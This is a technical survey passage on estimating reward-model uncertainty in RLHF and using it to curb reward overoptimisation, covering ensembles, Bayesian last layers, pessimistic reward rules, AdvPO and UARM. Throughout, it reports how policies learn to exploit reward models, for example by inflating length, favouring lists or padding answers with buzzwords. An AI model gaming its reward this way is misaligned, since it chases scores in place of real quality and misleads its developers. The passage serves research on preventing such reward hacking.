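The most common method is to train K reward models on the same pairs with different random seeds. The seed sets the starting values of the new weights and the order of the data. The mean of the K scores then serves as the reward and their standard deviation as the uncertainty:

$$\bar r = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} r_k, \qquad u = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(r_k - \bar r)^2}$$

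The scores have to be on a common scale first, because under Bradley–Terry a different constant can be added to each model's scores for a prompt. Suppose one model scores responses A and B at 1 and 0, and another scores them at 4 and 3. The standard deviation for A is 2.1, even though both models score A one point above B. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) adds a small penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each pair, which centres them on zero.

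A small ensemble of reward models gives only a rough estimate of the spread in their scores. Hahami and colleagues put the relative error of the variance estimate at √(2/(K − 1)), where K is the number of models. With five models the error is 71%, and reducing it to 10% would take 201 models. Each member of a full ensemble is also a large model that must be trained, then kept in memory while the policy trains.

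Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) makes the members much smaller. It freezes the original network and adds the product of two thin matrices to its weight matrices, so each member consists only of these additions. In *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built a five-member ensemble this way, training only 1.25% as many parameters as the 7 billion in the underlying model. Every member still has to score the policy's responses.

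Members that share a frozen network tend to resemble one another. Zhai and colleagues therefore stacked one of the thin matrices from each member into a single matrix A and rewarded a high value of

$$\frac{\|A\|_*}{\|A\|_F}$$

The numerator, the nuclear norm, is the sum of A's singular values, and the denominator is the square root of the sum of their squares. The ratio is low if the members are near-copies and rises as they use more independent directions. On Anthropic's helpfulness data, accuracy was 68.5% for a single fully trained model, 71.0% for a plain LoRA ensemble and 72.0% with the diversity term. On summaries, the diversity term made no difference to accuracy. The reported calibration errors improved slightly, but they all lie between 0.48 and 0.52, which is hard to interpret because a model that is right 70% of the time and always 100% confident would have an ordinary calibration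 error of only 0.30.

In *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) build an ensemble from one shared network with three separate last layers, which needs only slightly more computing resources than a single model. They note that Gleave and Irving had found that an ensemble of this kind improved calibration, but that its uncertainty was only weakly related to the model's errors.

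### Bayesian last layers

A Bayesian last layer needs only one reward model. If the features are fixed, fitting θ to preference pairs is logistic regression on the difference between the chosen and rejected features. The method starts from a normal prior on θ with variance 1/λ and approximates the posterior by another normal distribution, whose width depends on how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. This gives

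$$H = \lambda I + \sum_i w_i\,(z_c^i - z_r^i)(z_c^i - z_r^i)^\top, \qquad u(x,y) = \sqrt{z^\top H^{-1} z}$$

The weight w_i is p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability that the chosen response wins. The matrix H records the directions in which the training pairs differed. A response has low uncertainty if its features lie in directions where many pairs differed.

Suppose responses have two features, politeness and legal content, and the responses in each of 100 pairs differ by 1 in politeness but not in legal content. If λ and every w are set to 1 for simplicity, a response with only the politeness feature has an uncertainty of 0.10, and one with only the legal feature has an uncertainty of 1.0.

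*Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ton and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar formula but builds the matrix from each response's own features instead of the differences between paired responses. This can understate the uncertainty about a feature. If both responses in all 100 pairs had the same legal content, the labels would still provide no information about its value, but the uncertainty of the legal response would fall from 1.0 to about 0.10.

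Once H is inverted, computing u for each new response takes about d² multiplications, where d is the number of features. For d = 4,096 that is about 17 million, far less computation than running the reward model. However, the formula covers only uncertainty about the last layer. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for an infinitely wide network, the error in the score is at most a multiple of u plus a constant. The constant must account for any error caused by what the features miss. If a valid proof and a subtly flawed one have nearly the same features, both get nearly the same u.

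### Models that output a spread

A distributional reward model outputs a range of scores for each response. One version predicts a mean and a variance, and another predicts quantiles, such as the score that the response has a 10% chance of falling below. Hahami and colleagues cite two examples, Dorka's quantile model and a model by Sun and colleagues that extends Bradley–Terry to output a distribution.

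In the mean-and-variance version, the model can account for disagreement between labels by increasing the spread. *RewardUQ* shows that adding normal noise to both scores moves the Bradley–Terry probability towards 50%. For example, a gap of 2 points without noise gives the better response an 88% chance of winning. If each score has a standard deviation of 2, the chance drops to about 73%, which is also the chance for a gap of 1 point with no spread. The win rate on one pair therefore can't distinguish a large gap with noise from a smaller gap without it, so the model has to learn the spread from how responses fare across many different pairs.

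The distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty can be made exact for a preference label. Let p_θ be the probability, under weights θ, that the first response wins. The variance of the label then splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}[Y] = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_\theta[p_\theta]}_{\text{epistemic}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta[p_\theta(1-p_\theta)]}_{\text{aleatoric}}$$

If every member of an ensemble predicts 50%, the epistemic uncertainty is 0 and the aleatoric uncertainty is 0.25. If half the members predict 10% and half predict 90%, the average is still 50%, but the epistemic uncertainty is 0.16 and the aleatoric uncertainty is 0.09. More labels would help only in the second case.

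| Estimator | What the spread mainly captures | Extra cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full ensemble | Epistemic: differences between trained models | K models to train, store and run |
| LoRA ensemble | Epistemic, but members may be too alike | Few extra weights, K evaluations per response |
| Bayesian last layer | Epistemic, for the last layer only | One matrix product per response |
| Quantile or distributional model | Largely aleatoric: label disagreement | A few extra outputs |

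Ensemble disagreement and predicted spread do not fully separate uncertainty due to limited data from uncertainty due to noisy labels. When data are scarce, label noise also makes ensemble members disagree more. A distributional model predicts its own spread, so on an unfamiliar response the spread can be as wrong as the score.

### Helping or herding?

Eisenstein and colleagues tested how much an ensemble's members need to differ. They pretrained T5, a Google language model, from scratch five times with different seeds at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). They then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times as a reward model, again with different seeds, which produced 25 reward models for each task and size. From these they built some five-member ensembles whose members differed in pretraining seed, and others whose members shared a pretrained model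 and differed only in fine-tuning seed.

The three tasks were summarising Reddit posts (TL;DR), writing an assistant's next turn in a conversation (Helpfulness), and writing news summaries that are consistent with the article (XSum/NLI). The reward models for the first two learned from human preference pairs, while those for the third learned to judge whether one text follows from another.

The 25 models looked almost interchangeable on held-out data. The largest ones had an average accuracy of 71.4% on TL;DR, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. Their scores differed more once a reward model was used for selection. When one model picked the best of 64 summaries, it scored the winner 2.21 points higher on average than a random summary. The gain was 1.96 points when measured by models with the same pretraining, and 1.68 when measured by models with different pretraining. So about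 a quarter of the apparent gain was specific to one pretrained model and its fine-tuning, and comparing models that differed only in their fine-tuning seed revealed less than half of that.

The table gives the percentage of prompts on which a larger T5 reward model scored the selected response higher than one from the starting policy. Each response was selected from 64 candidates for TL;DR and 32 for Helpfulness, and the ensembles used the mean score.

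| Task and reward model size | Single model | Different fine-tuning seeds | Different pretraining seeds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TL;DR, 220 million | 68.5 | 70.0 | 72.1 |
| TL;DR, 770 million | 79.2 | 81.4 | 85.0 |
| TL;DR, 3 billion | 85.3 | 87.3 | 90.0 |
| Helpfulness, 220 million | 72.7 | 74.1 | 75.2 |
| Helpfulness, 770 million | 75.9 | 77.6 | 79.2 |
| Helpfulness, 3 billion | 77.9 | 80.5 | 81.6 |

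Varying the pretraining seed helped more in every row. Using the median, the minimum, or the mean minus the standard deviation instead of the plain mean made little difference, and the plain mean was usually the best or close to it. Much of the benefit therefore came from averaging out individual models' errors, without explicitly using the uncertainty. With Google's PaLM 2 as a second judge, ensembles again beat single models on both tasks, but the difference between the two kinds of ensemble was significant only on TL;DR.

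Reinforcement learning optimised harder against the reward models. When Eisenstein and colleagues lowered the KL coefficient from 0.05 to 0.025 with the smallest reward models on Helpfulness, the larger judge's score fell from 1.03 to −0.35 for single models and from 1.50 to 0.04 for the fine-tuning ensemble. It fell only from 1.75 to 1.22 for the pretraining ensemble, but the policy still overoptimised. On XSum/NLI, neither kind of ensemble helped much, because all the reward models gave high scores to very short summaries.

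### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for behaviours that the policies had learned from all the ensemble members. In the Helpfulness preference data, about 8% of responses were lists. After training, lists made up about half of the responses from the policy trained against the ensemble, and from the policies trained against three of its five members individually. On TL;DR, training against the ensemble doubled both the length of summaries and the length of the longest passage copied from the post. On XSum/NLI, summaries became shorter and left out numbers.

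Some of these habits can be traced to the annotators' preferences. Annotators slightly preferred longer summaries, and all the reward models extended that preference to summaries far longer than any they had seen. Members of an ensemble tend to disagree near the boundary between good and bad examples, where small changes in the weights change how an example is classified. Far from the training data, they can all extrapolate in the same direction, so the spread of their scores can stay small while the error grows.

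Write the score from member k as

$$r_k = r^* + b + \varepsilon_k$$

where r\* is the true reward, b is an error that all members share and ε_k is the error of that member alone. Averaging reduces ε, and the standard deviation measures ε. Neither has any effect on b. If five members score a worthless response at 3.1, 2.8, 3.0, 3.2 and 2.9, when its true reward is 0, the estimated uncertainty is 0.16 and the actual error is 3.0. More members would only estimate the wrong score more precisely. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves the corresponding result for policies: with a shared bias, an ensemble converges to the policy that is optimal for the biased average reward.

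When reward models share a blind spot, their agreement there is not evidence that they are correct. The members of Eisenstein and colleagues' best ensembles had different pretraining seeds but the same architecture, source of pretraining text and preference pairs, so they all lacked whatever was missing from those pairs. Low disagreement is better evidence when the members learned from different annotators or data.

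### Which estimator works best?

*RewardUQ* compared four estimators under the same conditions: 20 small neural networks on top of a frozen language model, eight LoRA adapters, a Bayesian last layer, and Monte Carlo dropout. Monte Carlo dropout randomly switches off parts of a DPO-trained model's final features 20 times and measures how much the implicit reward changes. The base models were general Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and Skywork models with up to 8 billion parameters, already trained on about 26 million preference pairs. *RewardUQ* trained the estimators on three preference data sets and tested them on RewardBench, a standard set of labelled comparisons.

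The main measure starts by calling a prediction confident if the intervals around the two scores don't overlap. Let a be the accuracy, CT the share of all pairs on which the model is confident and right, and CF the share on which it is confident and wrong. The ranking score is

$$\frac{CT}{a + 0.2\,(1-a)} - \frac{CF}{(1-a) + 0.2\,a}$$

A model that is right on 80% of pairs and confident about all of them scores 0.40. If it is instead confident and right on 60% of pairs, confident and wrong on 5%, and unsure about the rest, it scores 0.58. The measure favours a model that is unsure where it is wrong. Intervals too wide to be useful would score badly, although they would pass the separate calibration test for the bounds.

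The Bayesian last layer was the best estimator in most settings, but the ensemble of small networks beat it on one of the three training sets. The choice of base model mattered more than the choice of estimator. The Bayesian last layer and the ensemble both rely on frozen features, and both did much better on the Skywork models, whose features were already suited to judging responses. On the general Qwen3 models, they did worse than LoRA and dropout, which adjust the network itself. Larger models also did better, but the gains shrank with size, which the team attributes to overconfidence. Most earlier work started from general models, so the features may explain some of its disappointing uncertainty estimates.

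Calibration was similar across methods, with errors mostly below 0.1. However, the team trained no policy against these estimates, which is a large gap for present purposes. RewardBench can show whether an estimator gives high uncertainty on difficult pairs, but not whether it still does so on responses that a policy has found by searching for high scores.

### Using confidence to reconsider a judgement

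Some reward models are language models that read both responses and output a verdict, A or B. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CAMEL*, use the probabilities of these two tokens as a measure of confidence:

$$c(x) = \big|\log P(A \mid x) - \log P(B \mid x)\big|$$

If c is at least 5, meaning the model gives its first verdict a probability of about 99.3% or more, that verdict is final. Otherwise the model writes a short comparison of the two responses and gives a second verdict. Zhu and colleagues trained the model using GRPO, with a reward of +1 for a correct final verdict and −1 for a wrong one. They also forced the first verdict to be A in one copy of each example and B in another, so that the model would learn to revise a wrong first verdict.

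| When the model reconsiders | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never | 90.5 | 74.8 | 65.2 | 76.8 |
| When confidence is below 5 | 92.4 | 81.9 | 69.1 | 81.1 |
| Always | 92.8 | 84.2 | 71.6 | 82.9 |

The gated version achieves about 70% of the gain that comes from reconsidering every pair. (The 82.9% in the paper's abstract is for the version that always reconsiders.) The remaining 1.8 points come from pairs where the first verdict had at least 99.3% confidence, so reconsidering corrected more of these verdicts than it made wrong. The gate misses such confident errors by design. It also triggers reconsideration of pairs where both responses are equally good, because the verdict probability mixes epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. This wastes some computation but does little harm.

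### Calibration after the policy has moved

Calibration is an average over a set of responses, and training the policy changes that set. Suppose a reward model gives 90% confidence to a large group of held-out pairs. Ordinary pairs make up 95% of the group, and the model is right on 92% of them. The other 5% involve an odd style of response, and the model is right on only 52% of those. Overall it is right on 90% of the pairs, so it is perfectly calibrated on this group. If the policy learns the odd style and half of the pairs involve it, accuracy falls to 72%, although the reward model is unchanged and still gives 90% confidence.

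Selecting responses by score can make their intervals unreliable, even if the kinds of response stay the same. Suppose 64 equally good responses have scores with independent, normally distributed errors, and each score has a correct 95% interval. The interval misses the true quality 5% of the time for a response picked at random, but about 80% of the time for the response with the highest score. Conformal intervals, which set their width from errors on held-out examples, have the same limitation unless they correct for the change in distribution.

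There is some evidence that uncertainty estimates remain informative as the policy changes. Zhang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on labels from a 13-billion-parameter gold model, ran PPO, and recorded the responses every ten steps. Their last-layer uncertainty estimate rose as the gap between the learned and gold rewards widened. An ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter models tracked the gap less well, particularly on TL;DR, and increasing the ensemble to five models did not fix this. But the gap, the uncertainty and the KL divergence all tend to grow during training, so a harder test would be whether the estimate identifies the overscored responses among those produced at the same step.

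Zhai and colleagues found that the uncertainty of a plain LoRA ensemble rose steeply until the KL divergence reached about 50. After that, it hardly distinguished good responses from those of overoptimised policies, whose divergence was between 50 and 100. Adding the diversity term made the uncertainty rise more gradually across the whole range.

Developers can recheck calibration on the policy's current responses, but the labels need to come from an independent source. In Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, the larger T5 judge was trained on the same preference data as the reward models used in training, and it detected less overoptimisation than PaLM 2, which was not trained on that data.

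## What does penalising or down-weighting uncertain rewards do in reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning needs one reward per response, so a developer with several reward models must combine their scores. A pessimistic combination gives a lower reward when the models disagree. The developer can also leave the reward unchanged and limit how far a response with an uncertain reward moves the policy, either by strengthening the KL penalty on that response or by shrinking its update.

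### Three rules for combining scores

Coste and colleagues compared three rules. For a response with scores r₁ to r_K, these are

$$R_{\text{mean}} = \bar r, \qquad R_{\min} = \min_k r_k, \qquad R_{\text{var}} = \bar r - \lambda\sigma^2, \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(r_k-\bar r)^2$$

where λ sets the size of the variance penalty.

Suppose five models all give response A a score of 3, but give response B scores of 5, 5, 5, 5 and 0. A's reward is 3 under every rule. Taking the mean gives B a reward of 4, which ranks it above A. Taking the minimum gives B a reward of 0, which ranks it far below A. B's variance is 4, so the variance rule with λ = 0.5 gives it a reward of 4 − 0.5 × 4 = 2, one point below A. The right rule depends on why the fifth model disagrees. It may be the only one that has learned that B's style of answer is bad, or it may be a worse model.

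Using the lowest score across the reward models requires no coefficient to tune. If at least one model does not overrate a response, the lowest score is no higher than the response's true reward, so raising it raises a lower bound on true quality. That bound can be far below the policy's current quality, though, so quality can still fall. One unduly harsh model can also block a good response.

Putting the variance rule into the formula for the optimal policy shows how it works alongside the KL penalty:

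$$\pi^*(y|x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lambda\sigma^2(x,y)}{\beta}\right)\exp\!\left(\frac{\bar r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The uncertainty penalty has the same effect as replacing the reference policy with one that gives uncertain responses less probability. The KL penalty alone can't do this because it doesn't depend on how uncertain the rewards are. At β = 1 and λ = 0.5, the uncertainty penalty multiplies B's weight by e⁻², or about 0.14, and leaves A's unchanged.

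### One formula behind the three rules

Hahami and colleagues derive all three rules from a single formula. Let p be the distribution of possible rewards for a response, which in the example puts a probability of 20% on each model's score. Imagine an adversary who replaces p with another distribution Q to make the expected reward as low as possible, but who has to pay β times the KL divergence of Q from p. The lowest total the adversary can reach is the pessimistic reward:

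$$\tilde r = \min_{Q}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[r] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p)\Big\} = -\beta\log\mathbb{E}_p\!\left[e^{-r/\beta}\right]$$

The adversary's best choice, Q\*(r) ∝ p(r) exp(−r/β), is derived in the same way as the optimal policy, with the sign of the reward reversed. For response B at β = 1, it raises the probability of the 0 score from 20% to 97%. The expected reward falls to 0.13, and adding the KL penalty of 1.45 gives B a pessimistic reward of 1.58.

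When β is very large, any change to p is too expensive for the adversary, and the formula gives the mean. As β approaches zero, the adversary can put all the probability on the lowest score, and the formula gives the minimum. If p is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the result is exactly

$$\tilde r = \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}$$

which is the variance rule with λ = 1/(2β). For other distributions, the variance rule keeps only the first two terms of a series. The next term, κ₃/(6β²), depends on how lopsided the distribution is (κ₃ is the average cubed deviation from the mean).

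The table shows B's reward under each rule. A's reward is always 3, because its five scores agree.

| β | Mean | Variance rule, λ = 1/(2β) | Exact formula | Minimum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 4 | 3.80 | 3.78 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 2.00 | 1.58 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 4 | −4.00 | 0.40 | 0 |

At β = 0.25, the variance rule gives B a reward of −4, although no model scored it below 0. The rule assumes a normal distribution, whose lower tail has no end, and a small β lets the adversary go far into that tail. Hahami and colleagues show the same failure with a ten-model ensemble in which two members flag a suspect response. They still recommend the variance rule as the default for small ensembles, since a handful of scores says little about the distribution's shape beyond its variance. (They divide by K − 1 when estimating the variance, which would make B's reward 1.5 instead of 2 at β = 1.)

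The formula λ = 1/(2β) removes the need to tune λ separately only if the adversary's β equals the β in the policy's KL penalty. These are separate coefficients, which Hahami and colleagues set equal for simplicity, acknowledging that they need not be. Their paper is purely theoretical, so it doesn't test whether the equal setting works.

Setting the uncertainty penalty's coefficient λ to 1/(2β), where β is the KL coefficient, may not work well at the values of β that developers use. Coste and colleagues ran PPO with β = 0.01 and λ = 0.1, whereas the formula would give λ = 50. Under the formula, the penalty multiplies a response's weight by exp(−σ²/(2β²)), where σ is the standard deviation between the reward models' scores. At β = 0.01, a σ of only 0.05 points would reduce that weight by a factor of about 270,000.

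If p were exactly right and only average quality mattered, the mean would be the correct reward, because a policy's expected quality depends only on the mean reward of each response. Pessimism can help when either assumption fails. A developer may care more about avoiding terrible responses than about gaining excellent ones. Optimisation also favours responses whose scores are too high, so the ensemble's distribution tends to overestimate the rewards of the responses that the policy comes to produce.

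### Tests of the ensemble rules

Coste and colleagues followed the gold-reward design of Gao's team. Their policy had 1.4 billion parameters, and the reward model they used as the gold standard had 7 billion. They trained ensembles of five proxy reward models, mostly with 44 million parameters each, on two versions of the labels, one that matched the gold model's preferences and one with 25% of the labels flipped.

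With best-of-n sampling up to n = 12,500, all three rules did better than a single reward model, with final gold scores up to about 30% higher without label noise and up to about 75% higher with it. With noisy labels, the mean overoptimised, but the minimum and the variance rule did not. The average of five noisy models still has large errors on some responses, and a search through 12,500 candidates is likely to find those responses.

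In PPO without a KL penalty, the minimum and the variance rule reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 prevented it without notably lowering the gold score. In the noisy setting, a single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which significantly reduced performance, and the mean did best with 0.1. The pessimistic rules therefore still needed a KL penalty, but one twenty times smaller than the single reward model's, which left the policy freer to improve.

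With noisy labels, the variance of the five models' scores for the policy's responses grew about 2.5 times when PPO trained on the mean, but only by about 20% under the variance rule with λ = 0.1. This is consistent with the penalty keeping the policy away from responses on which the models disagreed, as intended. Ensembles of four or five models performed about equally well and noticeably better than ensembles of three, and most reasonable values of λ worked.

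Eisenstein's team, by contrast, found that the plain mean was usually as good as the pessimistic rules. They used larger reward models and did not add label noise, so the two results are compatible if pessimism helps mainly when the individual models are poor. In Coste's experiments, the gold model both produced the labels and judged the results, so the proxies could not learn any systematic bias of human annotators. The experiments therefore did not test whether pessimism would help against such a bias. It probably would not, because a penalty on disagreement misses errors that all the models share.

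Best-of-n can be pessimistic without an ensemble. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) calculates a lower confidence bound for each candidate's reward and picks the candidate with the highest bound. Under the paper's assumptions, the expected shortfall from the best choice shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of comparisons, so halving it takes four times as many.

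### Subtracting the standard deviation

Zhai and colleagues call their method uncertainty-penalised RLHF, or UP-RLHF. It uses their LoRA ensemble and subtracts the standard deviation u of the scores instead of the variance:

$$R(x,y) = \bar r(x,y) - \beta_u\big(u(x,y) - \bar u\big)$$

Subtracting ū, the average uncertainty of the responses seen so far, keeps the penalised rewards on a steady scale. The standard deviation has the same units as the reward, so if every reward doubles, the penalty doubles too. A variance penalty would quadruple, and the developer would have to retune λ.

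The method keeps a separate KL penalty, but Zhai and colleagues argue that this penalty is weak against some bad responses. Training estimates the KL divergence from sampled responses, each of which contributes log(π/π_ref). This term is negative when the policy gives a response less probability than the reference policy does, so the KL penalty becomes a small bonus. For instance, a response with half its reference probability gets a bonus of 0.69β. If the reward model also overrates the response, the ordinary objective does not penalise it when it is sampled, but the uncertainty penalty does, provided the ensemble's scores for it differ.

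On Reddit summaries, the team trained a 1.3-billion-parameter policy and judged it with a 6-billion-parameter gold model. The policy overoptimised significantly when trained on the ensemble's mean. With the uncertainty penalty, the gold score did not decline, and the uncertainty of the policy's responses stayed within a fairly narrow range. Both versions used the same kind of ensemble, so this comparison isolates the effect of the penalty.

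UP-RLHF also achieved a higher gold score than ordinary RLHF when both trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on Anthropic's helpfulness data. But ordinary RLHF used a single reward model in this comparison, so some of the gain may have come from averaging the ensemble's scores.

In the summary experiment, the penalised policy ended with a lower learned reward, and Zhai and colleagues suggest that the penalty discourages unfamiliar responses whether they are good or bad. They list excessive caution about good responses as a limitation.

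### A worst case for the whole policy

The rules so far penalise each response separately, as if every uncertain score could be too high at once. Zhang and colleagues argue that this is too pessimistic. Their adversarial policy optimisation (AdvPO) instead searches for the single reward model that would be worst for the policy as a whole.

AdvPO works with the last layer of one reward model. The data leave some doubt about its weights θ, so the method considers every θ in a region around the estimate θ̂:

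$$(\theta-\hat\theta)^\top M\,(\theta-\hat\theta) \le b^2$$

The matrix M summarises the features in the training data, and b sets the size of the region. The region is narrow in directions that the data cover well. AdvPO then maximises the policy's reward under the worst θ in the region, relative to the reward of a set of reference responses, which are good existing answers to the same prompts. This worst case has an exact solution, so training does not have to search for it. The penalty is

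$$b\sqrt{g^\top M^{-1} g}, \qquad g = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[z] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{reference responses}}[z]$$

The vector g is the difference between the average features of the policy's responses and those of the reference responses.

Suppose half of the policy's responses are formal, with a value of +1 on a formality feature, and half are casual, with a value of −1. The weight on this feature might be wrong by up to 1 in either direction. Penalising each response separately would subtract 1 from every reward, since any one response might be overrated by that much. But the responses can't all be overrated at once. If the weight is too high, the formal responses are overrated and the casual ones are underrated by the same amount, so the average reward is still correct. The same is true in reverse if the weight is too low. If the reference responses are also balanced between formal and casual,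 AdvPO gives this policy no penalty.

The reference responses help in a similar way. If they contain as much legal language as the policy's responses, a wrong weight on legal language raises or lowers both averages equally, so the error cancels out. This protection applies only to average quality, and some individual responses may still be badly overrated.

Zhang and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter policies on Anthropic's helpful and harmless data (HH) and on Reddit summaries (TL;DR). They used human labellers as well as GPT-4 to compare responses, because GPT-4's judgements depended too much on the order of the responses. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that AdvPO won and lost; the rest were ties.

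| AdvPO against | HH, wins to losses | TL;DR, wins to losses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PPO | 31.0 to 20.0 | 75 to 18 |
| PPO with reference responses | 35.5 to 25.0 | 55 to 39 |
| Same last-layer estimate, separate penalties | 36.0 to 24.5 | 67 to 30 |
| Ensemble of three models, separate penalties | 43.0 to 30.5 | 77 to 20 |
| LoRA ensemble, separate penalties | 65.5 to 19.0 | 84 to 16 |
| AdvPO without reference responses | 36.5 to 30.5 | 74 to 17 |

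AdvPO won every comparison, but the reference responses seem to explain much of its success on TL;DR, where they were high quality. Its lead over PPO was much smaller when PPO used them too, and AdvPO without them lost heavily to the full version. In plain PPO, subtracting a reference response's reward does not change which policy is best, since it lowers every reward for that prompt by the same amount. The subtraction may have helped by making training steadier.

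Separate penalties also helped somewhat. With the last-layer estimate, they beat ordinary PPO 33.5% to 27.0% on HH and 50% to 30% on TL;DR. In another test, with a 13-billion-parameter gold model, PPO overoptimised on both data sets, while AdvPO kept the gold reward high and the KL divergence small.

### A stronger KL penalty on uncertain responses

Instead of lowering an uncertain reward, a developer can make it more expensive for the policy to act on it. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* multiplies each response's KL term by the variance of its reward:

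$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\left[\bar r(x,y) - \beta\,\sigma^2(x,y)\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}\right]$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives the optimal policy

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{\bar r(x,y)-\nu(x)}{\beta\,\sigma^2(x,y)} - 1\right)$$

where ν(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. If two responses have equal scores above ν, the one with the lower variance gains more. As the variance of a response grows, the fraction approaches zero, and the response ends up with about 37% of its reference probability, almost regardless of its score. Subtracting a large enough penalty would push the probability towards zero instead.

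(The paper gives the solution as π_ref exp(r̄/(βσ²)), rescaled to add up to 1. This can't be right in general, because adding a constant to every reward would change that policy, although it does not change which policy maximises the objective.)

The main experiment used GPT-2 as the policy and an ensemble of ten reward models built on a 2-billion-parameter model. An 8-billion-parameter reward model supplied the true reward. The team trained eighty policies with ordinary PPO and eighty with the variance-aware version. Average true reward was 0.31 for ordinary PPO and 0.34 for the variance-aware version, a difference that was not statistically significant. The results varied much less with the variance-aware version, and the share of policies worse than the reference policy fell from 29% to 5%. This reliability is useful to a developer who will train only one policy.

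Six further comparisons, with policies of 0.5 and 7 billion parameters, are weaker evidence. A large language model read each response and gave a range of scores, such as 40 to 60, to represent disagreement among people. Training used a random score from the range, and the evaluation treated the midpoint as the true reward. This made the uncertainty estimate correct by construction, which a developer can't count on with a learned reward model. The risk of ending up below the reference policy fell in all six comparisons, but sometimes only slightly, such as from 48% to 41%.

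The variance-aware version also changed the overall strength of the KL penalty. A response with a range of 40 to 60 has a variance of 33, so its KL term counted 33 times as much as in ordinary PPO. A comparison with ordinary PPO at a higher KL coefficient would have shown how much of the benefit came from penalising uncertain responses more than others.

### Smaller updates for uncertain responses

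GRPO can magnify an error in one response's score because it compares each response with the others in its group. The result of this comparison, called the response's *advantage*, sets the direction and size of its update. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four responses to a request for a brief, practical tip. The reward model gives 8 to a short, useful response and 20 to a long, repetitive one full of bold text and buzzwords. The group mean is 9, so the useful response has an advantage of −0.15 and the padded one has +1.66. Training therefore makes the useful response less likely and the padded one much more likely.

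UARM shrinks the advantage of a response when the reward model's score is uncertain. The reward model is trained on numerical ratings and outputs a series of quantiles, which divide the range of possible rewards into bins of equal probability. UARM measures uncertainty with a form of conformal prediction. It first finds how many adjacent bins it must join to cover the true rating for 90% of held-out examples. For a new response, it takes the narrowest block of that many adjacent bins and uses the block's width, w, as the measure of uncertainty.

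UARM converts each width into a noise variance. It subtracts the group's average noise variance from the variance of the group's rewards to estimate the real differences in quality, s². The new advantage is

$$\tilde A_i = \frac{s^2}{s^2+n_i}\cdot\frac{r_i-\mu}{s}, \qquad n_i = \left(\frac{w_i}{z}\right)^2$$

where n_i is the noise variance of response i, μ is the group's mean reward, and z is 1.645 for a 90% interval. The first fraction is close to 1 for a response with little noise and close to 0 for a very noisy one.

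The formula for n_i overstates the noise. A 90% interval for a normal distribution is 2 × 1.645 standard deviations wide, so dividing its width by 1.645 gives twice the standard deviation, and squaring that gives four times the variance. If the real noise makes up more than a quarter of the variance in a group's rewards, the formula therefore subtracts more than the whole variance. UARM then sets s² to a tiny positive number, and almost all the advantages in the group shrink to nearly zero, so the policy learns little from that prompt.

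The method also solves only half of the original problem, because it reduces the padded response's advantage but leaves the useful response below the group mean. It still uses the ordinary mean, which the doubtful score of 20 has pulled up to 9. Suppose the noise variance is 100 for the padded response and 1 for each of the others. The padded response's advantage falls from +1.66 to about +0.40, but the useful response's advantage also falls, from −0.15 to −0.22, because s is smaller than the original standard deviation. The other three responses average 5.3, so a mean that gave the doubtful score little weight would put the useful response above average.

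Pan and colleagues report in their abstract that UARM reduces reward hacking, but their experiments test only the reward model, so they have not shown that it improves a policy. They took the half of the test responses with the narrowest intervals and measured how well the model predicted the ratings. On HelpSteer, UARM explained 54% of the variance in ratings, compared with 53% for the best rival method and 36% for a method without uncertainty estimates, which was tested on a random half of the responses. UARM was also the best on the other two data sets. Pan and colleagues leave broader tests of policy training to future work, and warn that the intervals may become less reliable as the policy moves away from the training data. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, which also shrinks uncertain rewards, does train policies, but in grid worlds and simulated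 robots.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proposes SignCert-PO, which gives a response less weight if a small error in the reward model could reverse the sign of its advantage. That sign determines whether training makes the response more or less likely. In a toy problem, the responses that exploited the reward model had the largest advantages. Dr. GRPO, a GRPO variant, converged on them, and true reward collapsed. SignCert-PO gave them little weight and achieved the highest true reward.

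The toy problem also included a single penalty on the whole policy, similar to AdvPO's. This penalty helped only partly and was too conservative, because it applied the same correction to every response, whether or not its score was reliable. Zhang and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about which approach is more conservative, so the answer may depend on how the reward model's errors are distributed.

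### When uncertainty should raise the reward

Penalising uncertainty, known as pessimism, makes sense when the preference data are fixed, because a response that the reward model overrates stays overrated and the policy can keep exploiting it until training ends. If annotators label new responses as the policy trains, trying an uncertain response produces a label that helps to correct the reward model. It can then be worth adding a bonus for uncertainty instead, which is known as optimism.

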